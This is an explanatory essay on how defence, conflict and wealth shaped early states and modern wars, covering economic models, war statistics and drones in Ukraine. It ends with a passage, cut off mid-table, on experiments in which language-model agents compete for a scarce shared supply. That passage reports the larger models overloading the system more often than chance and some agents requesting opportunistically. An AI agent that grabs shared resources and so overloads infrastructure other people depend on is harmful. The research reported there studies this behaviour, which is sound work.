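Deserts to the east and west of the Nile, and the sea to the north, kept most enemies away from Egypt, and few hostile peoples could live close by. Sumer lay on an open plain below mountains inhabited by the Gutians and Elamites, who saw its cities as rich targets for raids. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that almost all Mesopotamian cities had walls, while almost no Egyptian ones did. They conclude that Egypt started with a high κ, whereas the Sumerians had to build theirs.

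Walls and moats required a lot of labour. By one estimate, the moat at Dur-Jakin, a much later Babylonian city, took 10,000 men three and a half months. To show that Sumer had the resources for such projects, Dal Bó and colleagues point to its fish, river transport and fertile soil. They also note that the region had all eight of the first Neolithic crops and four of the five most important domestic animals. The crops and animals are weaker evidence than the rivers, because they were found across the Fertile Crescent, including in many places that never produced a city.

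The order of events at Uruk, the largest Sumerian city, fits the model less well. The model's settler builds defences first and prospers afterwards, but Uruk seems to have grown large before it had its great wall. According to Van Ess, in *Uruk the Birth of Architecture and Urban Life*, Uruk was already a large urban centre by 3500 BC, and its 8.7 km wall with 900 buttresses came later, probably in the time of King Gilgamesh, around the 27th or 26th century BC. The Metropolitan Museum of Art also places the wall after 2900 BC, while W. W. Norton's *Urbanization in the Uruk Period, c. 3800–3100 BCE* puts it in the last centuries before 3000 BC. All of these dates make it hard to claim that the great wall made Uruk's wealth possible. They do not rule out the model's order, because smaller early defences may have disappeared, and settlements in the Jordan Valley had walls before they were big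 enough to call cities.

Egypt had some walls too. Moeller (2005), in *Evidence for Urban Walling in the Third Millennium BC*, describes a tradition of enclosure walls that began very early. Carved palettes from late prehistory seem to show walled settlements alongside scenes of fighting, which scholars often interpret as local struggles that led to a single state. The deserts could keep out foreigners but could not protect Egyptian towns from one another. The model has only one challenger, so we can learn little from it about this danger.

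A later episode supports the model's basic logic. *Settlement Development and Built Remains of the Third Intermediate Period* suggests that people moved behind the walls of Medinet Habu for safety when tribal raids on the west bank of the Nile increased. Egyptians seem to have relied on walls when the desert no longer protected them enough. But ancient rulers also built walls to separate temples from ordinary ground, control access, and display their power, so a wall alone doesn't prove that its builders feared raiders.

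### Other explanations

Dal Bó and colleagues use Egypt and Sumer to illustrate their model, not to test it. Both are successes, and nobody has measured κ or ρ for either. A proper test would also need places with rich soil and poor defences where people chose to stay poor, but such places leave few archaeological remains. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, notes that only a handful of the thousands of early societies became civilisations independently.

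Even the list of successes is disputable. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, describes eight places that scholars usually count as the first states, among them Uruk, Egypt, the Indus valley and the Oaxaca valley in Mexico. When Heldring compared them with 51 other early societies, the two groups showed similar variation in centralisation and in whether they had officials, priests or writing. Heldring thinks the usual list reflects scholarly habit more than a consistent rule. If so, a theory of why civilisation succeeded in a few places and failed elsewhere may partly be explaining which sites archaeologists chose to call civilisations.

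Recent foreign aid provides more cases. The model implies that extra income helps a state that can defend itself but worsens conflict in one that cannot. Dal Bó and colleagues cite some studies in which aid reduced conflict, others in which aid prolonged it, and a review that found that aid backfires unless recipients have security. These mixed results are consistent with the model, although aid can also fail for many other reasons, such as corruption.

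The model also leaves out alliances. Its settler can deter an attack only by force, which Dal Bó and colleagues defend by arguing that pacts probably mattered less when the first states formed. But Van Ess writes that a secure life in southern Mesopotamia depended on agreements with neighbouring settlements, and later with more distant ones, and that these required specialised negotiators. Alliances with neighbours could have protected Sumer's canals using fewer resources than walls, and could have made a city safer even if it was not yet rich.

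The model also does not distinguish between rulers and subjects. The settler can stand for a village of equals or for a despot who takes the entire surplus, and its decisions are the same in either case. A well-defended kingdom could therefore count as prosperous in the model because it produces a large surplus, while the farmers who dig its canals live no better than before.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro used Egypt's deserts to support a different theory, in which barriers matter because they keep people in. *Early State Formation*, an article that rejects this theory, summarises its premises: people who cannot leave fight over scarce resources, and the winners rule the losers. Both theories predict an early state in a fertile valley surrounded by desert, so we cannot use Egypt's geography to decide between them.

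Evidence from Sumer suggests that the need to share water, and not only the need for defence, led people to form states. Heldring explained in an interview with the American Economic Association that the Euphrates and Tigris were once a single river and reached their present courses through several sudden shifts. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring used these shifts to compare places that lost their river with places that kept it. According to AEA Research Highlights' *Testing two theories of the origin of government*, they found that states were more likely to form where people had lost access to a river and needed large irrigation projects to replace it. They conclude that small settlements joined together to build irrigation systems that none could build alone. This does not contradict the idea that Sumer's wealth also needed protection.

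## Societies that spread by conquest

The settler in Dal Bó and colleagues' model could lose its land but could never take anyone else's. Real societies have often done both, and the winners have usually imposed their laws, taxes and customs on the land they took. In *Anti-Malthus*, Levine and Modica (2013) asked which kind of society this process favours in the long run. They conclude that, among societies that are willing to expand and whose members have no reason to break the rules, it favours the one with the most resources left for conflict after meeting its other needs. This is neither the most populous society nor the one where people live best.

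### How the model works

The model divides a region into many identical plots of land. The people on each plot choose how to live, including how much to work and how many children to have, and settle into a stable arrangement, a Nash equilibrium. Many arrangements are stable in this sense, including miserable ones, because neighbours can punish anyone who breaks with custom. People think only about their own plot and the present period, so nobody chooses an arrangement because it wins wars.

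Plots whose people are willing to ally form a society. Each plot adds state power, the ability to disrupt neighbours and withstand them, and the society's total matters in a conflict. Levine and Modica point out that Singapore is richer per head than China but would be easier to conquer than Shanghai, because the Chinese military would defend Shanghai.

Once every plot is stable, only conflict can change anything. In each period, conflict may disrupt one plot, whose people then try new ways of living until they reach a stable arrangement again. If they settle without joining a strong expansionary neighbour, that neighbour will probably disrupt them again, and this continues until they join it.

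An expansionary society at least as strong as its rival has a good chance of disrupting it, while a very small one has almost none. Levine and Modica treat the chance of a rare event as roughly ε^r, where ε is a small number and r is the resistance that attackers must overcome. Suppose two societies take turns ruling the whole region, and the total resistance to toppling them is 3 for the stronger and 2 for the weaker. If ε is 0.1, the stronger society stays in power for about 1,000 periods at a time and the weaker for about 100, so the stronger rules 91% of the time. If ε is 0.01, its share rises to 99%.

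The main theorem generalises this. If there are enough plots, then as ε approaches zero, the region spends nearly all its time under the strongest society that is both internally stable and expansionary. A long enough run of bad luck will still bring down any society.

Each condition excludes some powerful societies. The strongest may be what Levine and Modica call a barbarian horde, whose members fight harder than their own interests justify. Hordes do much of the conquering in the model, as Alexander and Tamerlane did in history, but their empires soon collapse because the fighters or their descendants come to prefer comfort to war. A society that does not expand also fails, because it does not try to retake the plots it loses, so rivals can take its land one plot at a time.

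This second exclusion is bad news for a rich group that only wants to be left alone, but it depends on a narrow definition of peacefulness. In the model, a non-expansionary society never disrupts a neighbour, however strong it is, so it cannot even retake land it has just lost. A state that never starts a war but always recovers its own territory would behave quite differently. Levine and Modica also mention that the Swiss may accept heavy military spending and universal service because the army will never fight abroad. Their main results exclude this possibility by assuming that people's economic choices do not depend on whether their society is expansionary.

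### Free resources

Levine and Modica measure strength by free resources, the output left after a society has covered subsistence, incentives to work, and other claims such as transfer payments and elite consumption. The title *Anti-Malthus* refers to Thomas Malthus's argument that population tends to grow until people have just enough to live on. A society in that condition can't support an army because its people need all their working time to grow food.

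Suppose a plot's output is 20 times the square root of its population, and each person needs one unit to survive:

| Population | Output | Output per head | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 1.3 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 0 |

Free resources peak at 100 people, when half the output is free, and fall to zero at 400. Selection by conflict therefore favours a population well below the Malthusian limit but far above the size at which each person produces the most.

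Better technology does not necessarily make people richer. If output doubles to 40 times the square root of population, free resources peak at 400 people instead of 100, and output per head at the peak is still 2. Output per head can even fall. Suppose 100 foragers produce 3 units each and 500 farmers on the same land produce 1.5 each. The farmers have 250 free units and the foragers 200, so the farmers can take over even though each produces half as much. Levine and Modica use this reasoning to interpret Bowles and Choi's argument that early farming lowered individual welfare but spread because farming societies conquered the others. Once the land cannot hold more people, only higher output per head can add to free resources, so further technological progress makes people richer.

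Free resources count only if a society turns them into state power. In Levine and Modica's terms, people must take their surplus as swords, although they prefer jewellery. Suppose one society has 300 free units and puts 20% of them into state power, while its rival has 50 and puts in 90%. The richer society has 60 units of power to its rival's 45 and still keeps 240 units for other uses. It would stay ahead as long as it put in more than 15%. In Hirshleifer's model the poorer side could catch up by fighting harder, but here it has only 5 units left to add.

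The 240 units may also provide some protection. Levine and Modica count jewellery as part of state power if people can easily convert it into swords in wartime. How much protection the units provide depends on how quickly the society can convert them.

A society's survival may depend more on its power in its worst years than in an average one. In a chapter for Bisin and Federico's *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), Levine and Modica let state power rise and fall with booms, recessions and changes of government. The society that lasts is then the one whose lowest level of power is higher than its rivals'. A society that has 60 units of power in good years but 40 in a slump would do worse than one that always has 45. A rich society that neglects its defences from time to time could therefore lose to a poorer but steadier rival.

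### High taxes and low welfare

So far, selection by conflict seems to favour prosperous societies somewhat. But a society's free resources are what it has left after paying its people, so one way to increase them is to pay people less.

Suppose that working hard is as bad for a worker as losing 1 unit of output, and that it raises the chance of success from a quarter to a half. If a success is worth 6 units, hard work adds 1.5 units on average, which is more than the worker loses. A society that cannot punish failure has to pay the worker 4 units for each success to make the effort worthwhile. This leaves it with 1 unit of free resources on average, whereas it would have 1.5 if it paid nothing and let the worker idle. If it can instead punish each failure with something as bad as losing 4 units, the worker tries hard without pay and the society has 3 units on average. Levine and Modica compare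 this to slavery. They think that innovative work resembles the case without punishment, because effort is hard to detect, so a society that maximises free resources may not find innovation worth paying for.

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, apply the same idea to government. Officials build up state power, a, because it helps them to collect taxes. Institutions such as courts and elections limit how far they can use it against taxpayers, and χ measures their freedom to do so on a scale from 0 to 1. With one choice of values for the model's other quantities,

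tax rate = 4χa

output = 1 − (tax rate / 0.8)

officials' gain = tax rate × output − a

Output falls as taxes rise because people work less. Officials choose the a that gives them the largest gain. In this table, output without taxes is 100, and the last column deducts both taxes and the cost of effort:

| Officials' freedom, χ | Tax rate | Output | State power | Officials keep | Producers' net gain |
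|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 92 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 75 | 10 | 5 | 23 |
| 1 | 30% | 63 | 7.5 | 11 | 16 |

Conflict favours the third row, where state power is highest, even though producers there are left with little more than half of what they would have without taxes. State power is lower in the fourth row because officials with no restraints can collect plenty of tax with a smaller army and keep more of the money for themselves.

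These numbers are based on the assumption that state power does nothing for producers. If it also gives them enough of something they value, such as safety, the same institutions can be best for both war and welfare. Levine and Modica doubt that safety is worth much in practice, because conquest is so rare that most military spending would fail a cost-benefit test. This is easier to accept for an average society over many centuries than for one with a hostile neighbour now.

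The model also leaves out continuing growth. If checks on officials make a society more inventive, the smaller share its state takes of a growing economy may eventually buy more power than the 10 units in the third row. Levine and Modica suggest that this happened in the Cold War. The Soviet Union took a high fraction of its output for the state. It could compete while technology favoured assembly lines, but probably not once technology favoured decentralised economies.

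### Outsiders who prevent a single dominant state

If winning land makes a society stronger, one state should eventually rule everything within reach. Levine and Modica find that a single state ruled China for 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years, and Persia for 84% of 1,201 years. India, and continental Europe after the fall of Rome, had a dominant state only briefly.

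They attribute the exceptions to outsiders, peoples who can attack or interfere in a region but whose own land is hard to invade. England, for example, was protected by the Channel and regularly supported the weaker side in European wars. In the model, a state that holds the whole region is safe if the ratio of the combined strength of the state and the outsiders to the outsiders' strength is high enough. Suppose the ratio must be at least 4. A state with a strength of 100 is safe from outsiders with a strength of 5, which gives a ratio of 21, but not from outsiders with a strength of 50, which gives a ratio of 3. Strong outsiders therefore prevent any single state from staying in control for long, which gives less extractive societies more time to survive.

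Levine and Modica estimate that England had about 8% of continental Europe's population and Scandinavia about 5%, while Central Asia had about 5% of India's and Mongolia less than half a percent of China's. The comparison with China is weak because the Mongolian estimate is for 1820, long after the Mongol conquests, and because invaders from the north founded two of the dynasties that count towards China's 72%. In the handbook chapter's pooled figures for China, India and Europe, which cover roughly two thousand years before the industrial revolution, the share of time under a single state is only 37%. Most of the world's people lived in these regions, and a balance between rival states was more common there than the single state the basic model predicts.

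A balance of power can itself do harm. The handbook chapter argues that outsiders who give moderate support to whichever side is losing can keep a war going for decades, as in Vietnam and Lebanon. In the prolonged wars it lists, between 86 and 400 people per 100,000 died each year. Where outsiders stepped in early and strongly enough to freeze the front, as in Korea, the figure was 26 or lower.

Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, revised the theory to explain why some balances of power produced less extractive societies. They divide each society into a military elite and a commercial elite, which pays the military one. In an inclusive society, these payments are low and the commercial elite makes the decisions. This elite has little to gain from conquest, because the military elite would receive the tribute, but a lot to lose if a more extractive neighbour takes over.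 Extra effort by the defenders makes little difference behind strong walls but matters much more once cannon can break them, so the commercial elite's willingness to defend itself then becomes an advantage. The model predicts a balance between inclusive societies when outsiders are strong and fortifications are weak.

This prediction and its counterparts fit 14 of the 15 periods that Levine and Modica classified in India, China and Europe. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, when one state ruled despite strong outsiders. The fit is limited evidence, because only two of the periods were inclusive, Song China and Renaissance Europe, and Levine and Modica judged for themselves which outsiders and fortifications were strong. When they recoded the doubtful cases as unfavourably as possible, the model still fitted 12 periods. They say the model does not apply after the 16th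 century, when Europeans became outsiders to the rest of the world and had no interest in preventing dominant states there.

### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

In these models people support their society because it pays them or punishes them. But soldiers often take risks for neighbours who stay at home. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses simulations to examine how such behaviour could have evolved among early humans living in small groups. Each simulated person inherits one trait that makes them generous or selfish towards their group and another that makes them hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Generous people make sacrifices to help their group, and tolerant people gain from peaceful exchange with other groups. People who are both generous and hostile do the fighting. Groups with more fighters tend to win, and their descendants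 replace some of the losers.

Generosity and hostility each put the individual at a disadvantage, so neither could spread alone. They could spread together because the combination helped groups win wars. The simulated populations tended to be either warlike, with many generous and hostile members, or peaceful, with many tolerant and selfish ones.

Conquest can spread a trait even when people with that trait have fewer children. Suppose fighters make up 50% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size, so 30% overall. In each generation they have 5% fewer children than the other members of their group. After ten generations, they make up 37% of the first group and 6% of the second. If the first group then wipes out the second and takes its land, fighters make up 37% of the whole population, more than at the start, although their share fell inside both groups. If the war comes only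 after thirty generations, they make up 18%, less than at the start.

The argument therefore depends on how often early groups fought and how much they differed from each other, and researchers disagree about both. The simulations show that war could have produced generosity within groups, but not that it did. Levine and Modica add that research on group selection usually overlooks stable social arrangements. If a group punishes people who refuse to fight, fighting may be in each member's interest, and the group can be strong without inherited generosity.

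### Testing selection by war against the map

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, asked how small groups that relied on face-to-face cooperation grew into huge anonymous societies, and why this happened only in some regions. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 km wide, started each farming square as an independent state, and let neighbouring states fight. In their model, states can acquire institutions that help large populations stay together. These institutions take resources to maintain and tend to disappear, but they help a state win wars, and a defeated square may have to adopt the winner's institutions. Mountains make attacks harder, while military technology based on horses spreads outwards from the Eurasian steppe and makes war more intense.

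The researchers then compared the places where large states formed in the simulation with a historical map. According to NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where one of them worked, the comparison covered 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Turchin reports in *Can math explain history* that the model explained two-thirds of the variation. When the researchers left out the spread of military technology, the model explained only 16%.

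This is a much harder test than fitting 15 periods, because the model has to be roughly right about thousands of places. But the drop to 16% means that most of the fit comes from where and when military technology spread, and the modellers took the technology's starting point from history instead of deriving it. The result supports the idea that large states formed where war was most intense. It is weaker evidence that conflict between neighbours would produce large states anywhere. It also concerns only the size of states, so it does not show whether the winners were rich or poor for their time, or how well their people lived.

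Later work has not settled how much of the pattern is due to war. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) compared rival explanations statistically and found that both factors in its title predict where large societies arose. Distance from the steppe fits the theory about war, but a long history of farming could also produce large states by giving people more food and more time to develop governments.

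Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated the same three thousand years with states that expand, conquer one another and sometimes collapse. To match the historical record, Bennett had to include particular advances in armies and farming in particular regions. Selection by war may therefore explain why such advances spread, but not why they first appeared where they did.

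Much of the quantitative research also relies on the same data. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat, a databank of past societies that Turchin helped to found. If Seshat's records of early armies or governments are wrong, several of these studies may be wrong in the same way.

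## What wars between richer and poorer states show

Song China, one of the two inclusive societies on Levine and Modica's list, was among the richest of its time. By about 1100 it had some 100 million people, very large cities and paper money. In 1127 it lost its capital, Kaifeng, and then the whole north to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria who had been subjects of a neighbouring empire little more than a decade earlier. The Mongols finished conquering the south in 1279. It looks like a clear case of a society that was conquered because it chose prosperity over defence.

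But the Song did not neglect military spending. Their records list about 380,000 soldiers in the early 970s and 1.26 million in the 1040s. Officials in the 1060s complained that the army took most of the state's revenue, and one put its share at five-sixths. These officials wanted reform and may have exaggerated, and the rolls included men too old to fight. Even so, a government that spent anywhere near that share on its army was not putting civilian spending ahead of defence.

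The Song dynasty's money bought less military strength than it should have. Its northern rivals held the best pasture, so the dynasty had to buy horses abroad and never had enough cavalry. Its founder was a general who seized power in a coup in 960, and later emperors guarded against another coup by moving commanders around, keeping them from forming close ties with their troops, and putting civilians in charge of strategy. When the Jurchen besieged Kaifeng early in 1126, the court paid them a huge ransom to leave. It also sent away troops who had come to relieve the city, and the Jurchen returned before the end of the year.

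The southern Song did much better, holding off the Mongols for more than forty years with walled cities and river fleets. But the Mongols were no longer poor when they conquered the southern Song in the 1270s, because they ruled northern China and could use its taxes, soldiers and shipbuilders.

### How often the stronger side loses

We can't judge from one dynasty how often this happens. The best-known count is in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a 2005 book by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, which covers about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. In his count, the stronger side won 71.5% of the wars, but its success rate fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 49% in the second half of the twentieth.

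To decide whether one side in a war was "strong", Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's result because that side probably has commitments elsewhere. He includes the war if the ratio is still at least 5 to 1. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. This gives a ratio of about 50 to 1, although the United States was only about ten times as large on either measure. A country needs only about 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent to count as strong.

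The calculation does not include wealth, and some of the weak winners were richer per head than the countries they beat. The case list in an earlier article, Arreguín-Toft (2001), *How the Weak Win Wars*, records China as the strong side that failed to win the Second Opium War and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95, and Israel's Arab opponents as the strong side that failed to win the Six-Day War of 1967. These wars are evidence that a smaller, more developed state can beat a larger, poorer one, though people usually cite the statistics to show nearly the opposite.

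The list also counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, as defeats for the strong side. A weak side that "won" may therefore only have avoided losing, though that may be enough for a group that wants to be left alone.

### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft explains these results by how the two sides fight. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to continue. A weak defender using an indirect strategy fights a guerrilla war, in which small units avoid open battle and inflict losses on the occupier. A strong attacker using one turns to what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians, putting them in camps, or bombing targets of no military value.

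If both sides choose the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage, so it should win quickly. If they choose different approaches, the weak side can avoid the strong side's main force and make the war last longer. The strong side won 76% of the wars where the approaches matched but lost 63% of those where they differed. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

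From 1830 to 1859, Russia fought the Murids of the Caucasus, who raided Russian forts from the mountains and disappeared into the forest, where Russian columns could not follow without heavy losses. Russia, the stronger side, had the resources to remove the cover the guerrillas depended on. It eventually cut down much of Chechnya's forest, brought up heavy guns, and destroyed the strongholds.

Arreguín-Toft also uses mismatched strategies to explain why strong sides have lost more often over time. After 1945, the great powers prepared for tank battles in Europe while rebels in many poorer countries copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods, so mismatches became more common. In the table, the second and third columns come from the book and the fourth from the article. The last column, a check on this explanation, is a recount of the article's case list that covers only wars in which the strategies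 matched.

| Period | Wars | Strong side won | Wars with mismatched strategies | Strong side won when strategies matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88% | 6% | 93% (28 of 30) |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 80% | 10% | 82% (51 of 62) |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65% | 16% | 60% (15 of 25) |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 49% | 22% | 60% (18 of 30) |

Mismatches became more common, but strong sides also began to lose many more of the matched wars. If the weak side's chance of winning each type of war had stayed at its average, the increase in mismatches would have raised its overall success rate by only about 6 percentage points, but the rate rose by 39. Of the 49 strong-side failures with listed strategies, 35 came in matched wars. Strategy seems to matter, but it doesn't explain most of the trend.

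Some of these classifications are also doubtful. The article's text describes the American war in Vietnam as mismatched, but its case list marks it as matched. The war involved four kinds of fighting at once. American troops usually won the pitched battles, but American bombing of the North failed to break its will. Reclassifying this one war would barely change the totals, but it shows how much the analysis depends on reducing a long war to a single label.

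### Winning by outlasting

An older explanation, which Andrew Mack proposed in 1975, is that a strong state fighting a small war abroad is not fighting for its survival, whereas its opponent is, so the strong state's public or elite tires of the war first. The weaker side makes the greater effort, as in the paradox of power, but for a different reason. In Mack's argument, the strong side holds back because it would survive a defeat.

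Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought the Boers, farmers of mostly Dutch descent in two small South African republics, partly because it believed that India's security depended on the sea route around the Cape. Mack's argument also cannot explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why the weak have won more often over time although the gap in power has not changed. Arreguín-Toft keeps the idea of political weariness but adds that it builds up slowly, and that mismatched strategies make wars last long enough for it to do so.

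Vietnam and Algeria fit both accounts. By Arreguín-Toft's assessment, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the war continued for four more years and the United States withdrew. France used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, and public anger at its methods helped drive it out of Algeria within about five years. Neither North Vietnam nor Algeria came close to conquering the country it defeated. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896 and Japan defeated Russia in 1905, also without conquering them. Cuba's rebels took over a whole state in 1959, but they were fighting for control of their own country.

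A strong state that loses in this way can withdraw with its wealth and territory largely intact, but the local ally it leaves behind may fall, as South Vietnam did in 1975.

Outlasting an invader is also much harder for a society with a lot to protect. Guerrillas cannot defend particular places, so they have to leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach. In 1870 France had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war against the Prussians, and considered fighting one, but surrendered when it risked losing Paris. The Boers chose guerrilla war, partly because they trusted the British to show restraint. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides. Guerrilla defence may fail completely against an enemy that wants the land and does not care what happens to its people.

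Delay can also fail when the stronger side has nowhere to withdraw to. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) compared types of civil war and found that irregular ones, in which rebels avoid open battle, last much longer than others, but the government usually wins. Rebels do better in conventional civil wars. Delay therefore does not generally favour the weaker side, and it probably helps most against a foreign army whose government can decide that the war is no longer worth continuing.

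The biggest problem with applying these statistics to a rich group with an armed neighbour is that they mostly cover large states invading small ones. Arreguín-Toft assumes in his theory that the strong side started the war, and he notes that, by another scholar's count, the weak side began only 11 of the wars on the list. The data contain very few cases like the Jurchen attack on the Song, so they give only weak support to the reassuring idea that weaker rivals outlast stronger states but do not conquer them.

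### Why richer armies fight better

Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, compared how well soldiers from rich and poor countries fight, man for man. Beckley measured this by the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. A ratio of 0.5 means the attacker suffered one casualty for every two it inflicted. The study used a database of 381 battles since 1900 and measured development by income per head.

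The richer side consistently did better. The main analysis covers 223 battles and controls for troops, tanks, aircraft, artillery, education, culture and government. It finds that an attacker with three times the defender's income per head suffers about 38% fewer casualties for each one it inflicts than an attacker with the same income as the defender. (This assumes that Beckley's equation uses natural logarithms.) Education made no clear difference once income was included. Recent coups made armies less effective, which fits the Song emperors' problem with their generals.

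Richer states have an advantage partly because their equipment is better. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns killed about 11,000 men and lost 49. In the Gulf War of 1991, American tanks could destroy Iraq's Soviet-built ones from up to 3,700 metres away, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage the American tanks. Rich countries can also afford to wear out their equipment in training. Soviet tank engines reportedly lasted 500 hours or less, so crews trained with their best weapons only once or twice a year.

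Spending on arms did not make up for low income per head. When Beckley added military spending per soldier to the other factors, it had no measurable effect, but income per head still did. Fascist Italy spent more on defence in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States, but it entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft and 3.5-ton tanks that faced 20-ton ones.

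This is good news for a group that invests in prosperity, because it suggests that growth makes each soldier more effective. It does not mean that the group can do without soldiers, because Beckley compares armies that fight and says explicitly that a rich country may choose not to build one.

The result also has weaknesses. Adding income per head raises the share of variation the analysis explains only from 42% to 46%. When Beckley replaced income with energy use or steel production per head, the effect disappeared once culture was included. The database overrepresents battles from the two world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars.

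A side that inflicts more losses than it suffers can still lose if the enemy has enough soldiers. Finland inflicted more losses than it suffered in the Winter War of 1939–40 against the Soviet Union. Arreguín-Toft's list still records the war as a win for the strong side, although Finland kept its independence.

### Net resources

An estimate of who will win a war must therefore account for both quantity and quality. A later article by the same scholar, *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that the usual measures exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries because they ignore what it costs to feed, police and govern so many people. It argues that power depends on net resources, which are what remains after these costs. Net resources are close to what Levine and Modica call free resources.

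Nobody has good figures for these costs over two centuries, so the article uses a rough substitute, total output (GDP) multiplied by output per head. It finds that this predicts the winners of wars and disputes better than total output alone. According to figures in Beckley's 2010 article, Britain's total output in 1850 was half of India's, but its income per head was four times as high. The combined measure therefore makes Britain twice as powerful as India, which Britain dominated by then.

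The substitute equals total output squared divided by population, so if two countries produce the same amount, the one with fewer people counts as stronger, whereas in Arreguín-Toft's measure more people always means more strength. The two measures can therefore disagree about which side was stronger in the same war, and this explains some of the apparent conflict between "the weak often win" and "the rich usually win". Neither measure accounts for distance or would have counted the Song's shortage of horses.

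### The wars that never happened

These figures cover only wars that somebody chose to fight. Beckley points out that when one side has a clear advantage in both strength and determination, war is unlikely because the other side usually gives in. The wars that do occur tend to be ones where the weaker side had something to offset its weakness, such as greater determination.

Imagine 100 disputes in which one country is far stronger than its opponent. In 90 of them the weaker country concedes. In the other ten it fights, because it has mountains to hide in or cares more about the issue, and it wins five. A record of the wars alone would show strong countries winning only half the time, although they got their way in 95 of the 100 disputes.

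The same problem applies to successful defence. When a rich state's army is good enough that nobody attacks it, there is no war to record, just as a settler in Dal Bó and colleagues' model who deters every attack never has to fight. We therefore cannot use statistics on wars to work out how many prosperous societies were safe because of what they spent on defence and how many were safe because no neighbour wanted to attack them.

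The kinds of war have also changed. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, studied all conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that new ones became far less frequent after 1950. Many of the nineteenth-century wars on Arreguín-Toft's list were colonial conquests. Of the 23 strong-side failures since 1950, eight were wars in which Britain, France or Portugal tried to keep a colony. The falling success rate may partly reflect the end of empires, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a war between neighbours over land they both want.

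### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war between a richer state and a poorer one. Russia has about four times Ukraine's population and roughly ten times its economic output, and Ukraine could not match Russia's supply of soldiers and shells. Much of Ukraine's defence came to depend on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera.

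In 2024 and 2025 such a drone cost about $500. Even if only one in ten hit anything, each hit would cost $5,000, while a tank costs several million dollars. Ukrainian officials said their country made about two million drones of all kinds in 2024, and Vladimir Putin said Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million that year. A country with a tenth of its opponent's economic output could therefore roughly match it in this one weapon, but not in tanks or aircraft.

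Drones especially helped defenders, because troops and vehicles have to move to attack, and anything that moves near the front is easy to see and hit. Russia captured about 4,000 square kilometres in 2024, less than 1% of Ukraine, with very heavy casualties. But the same weapons made it just as hard for Ukraine to retake land. In the contest formula, cheap drones seem to have raised the weight on the defender's effort without giving the poorer side a way to win the war outright.

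Away from the front, costs favoured the attacker. Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones cost an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 each, while an interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million. Cities and power stations cannot be hidden, and a defender that relied on Patriot missiles to protect them would run out of money long before the attacker did. Ukraine responded by building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, which brought the two sides' costs much closer together.

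Ukraine's allies supplied it with money, air defences and intelligence, and many of the parts in both sides' drones came from China. The war is evidence that cheap drones can help a poorer defender hold a front while others support it, but it does not show how long Ukraine could have held out alone.

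## AI agents competing for a limited resource and deciding whether to attack

Governments and generals made the decisions in the wars above, but AI agents may come to make some decisions like these. Such agents are AI systems that choose and carry out actions over several steps, and they already share computing power, budgets and calendars. Researchers have therefore begun to put them into small games where they compete for something scarce and can sometimes attack. Most of the agents run on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results of several games depend as much on the scoring rules as on the models.

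### Requests for a shared supply

The simplest games are based on the El Farol problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if not too many people go. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses the problem to represent infrastructure such as a power supply. In every round, three or four agents each decide whether to request one unit from a system that can supply one or two. They cannot talk to each other, and the system overloads if they request too much. The agents were small models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) and larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

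When four agents competed for two units, the system overloaded in 53.8% of rounds with the small models and 72.5% with the larger ones. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%. Agents that reason in the same way from the same record of past rounds tend to make their requests at the same time, whereas coin flips are independent.

Mori and Johnson then sorted 154 agents from all their runs into three types:

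| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Requests that succeeded | Longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 13% | 35 rounds |
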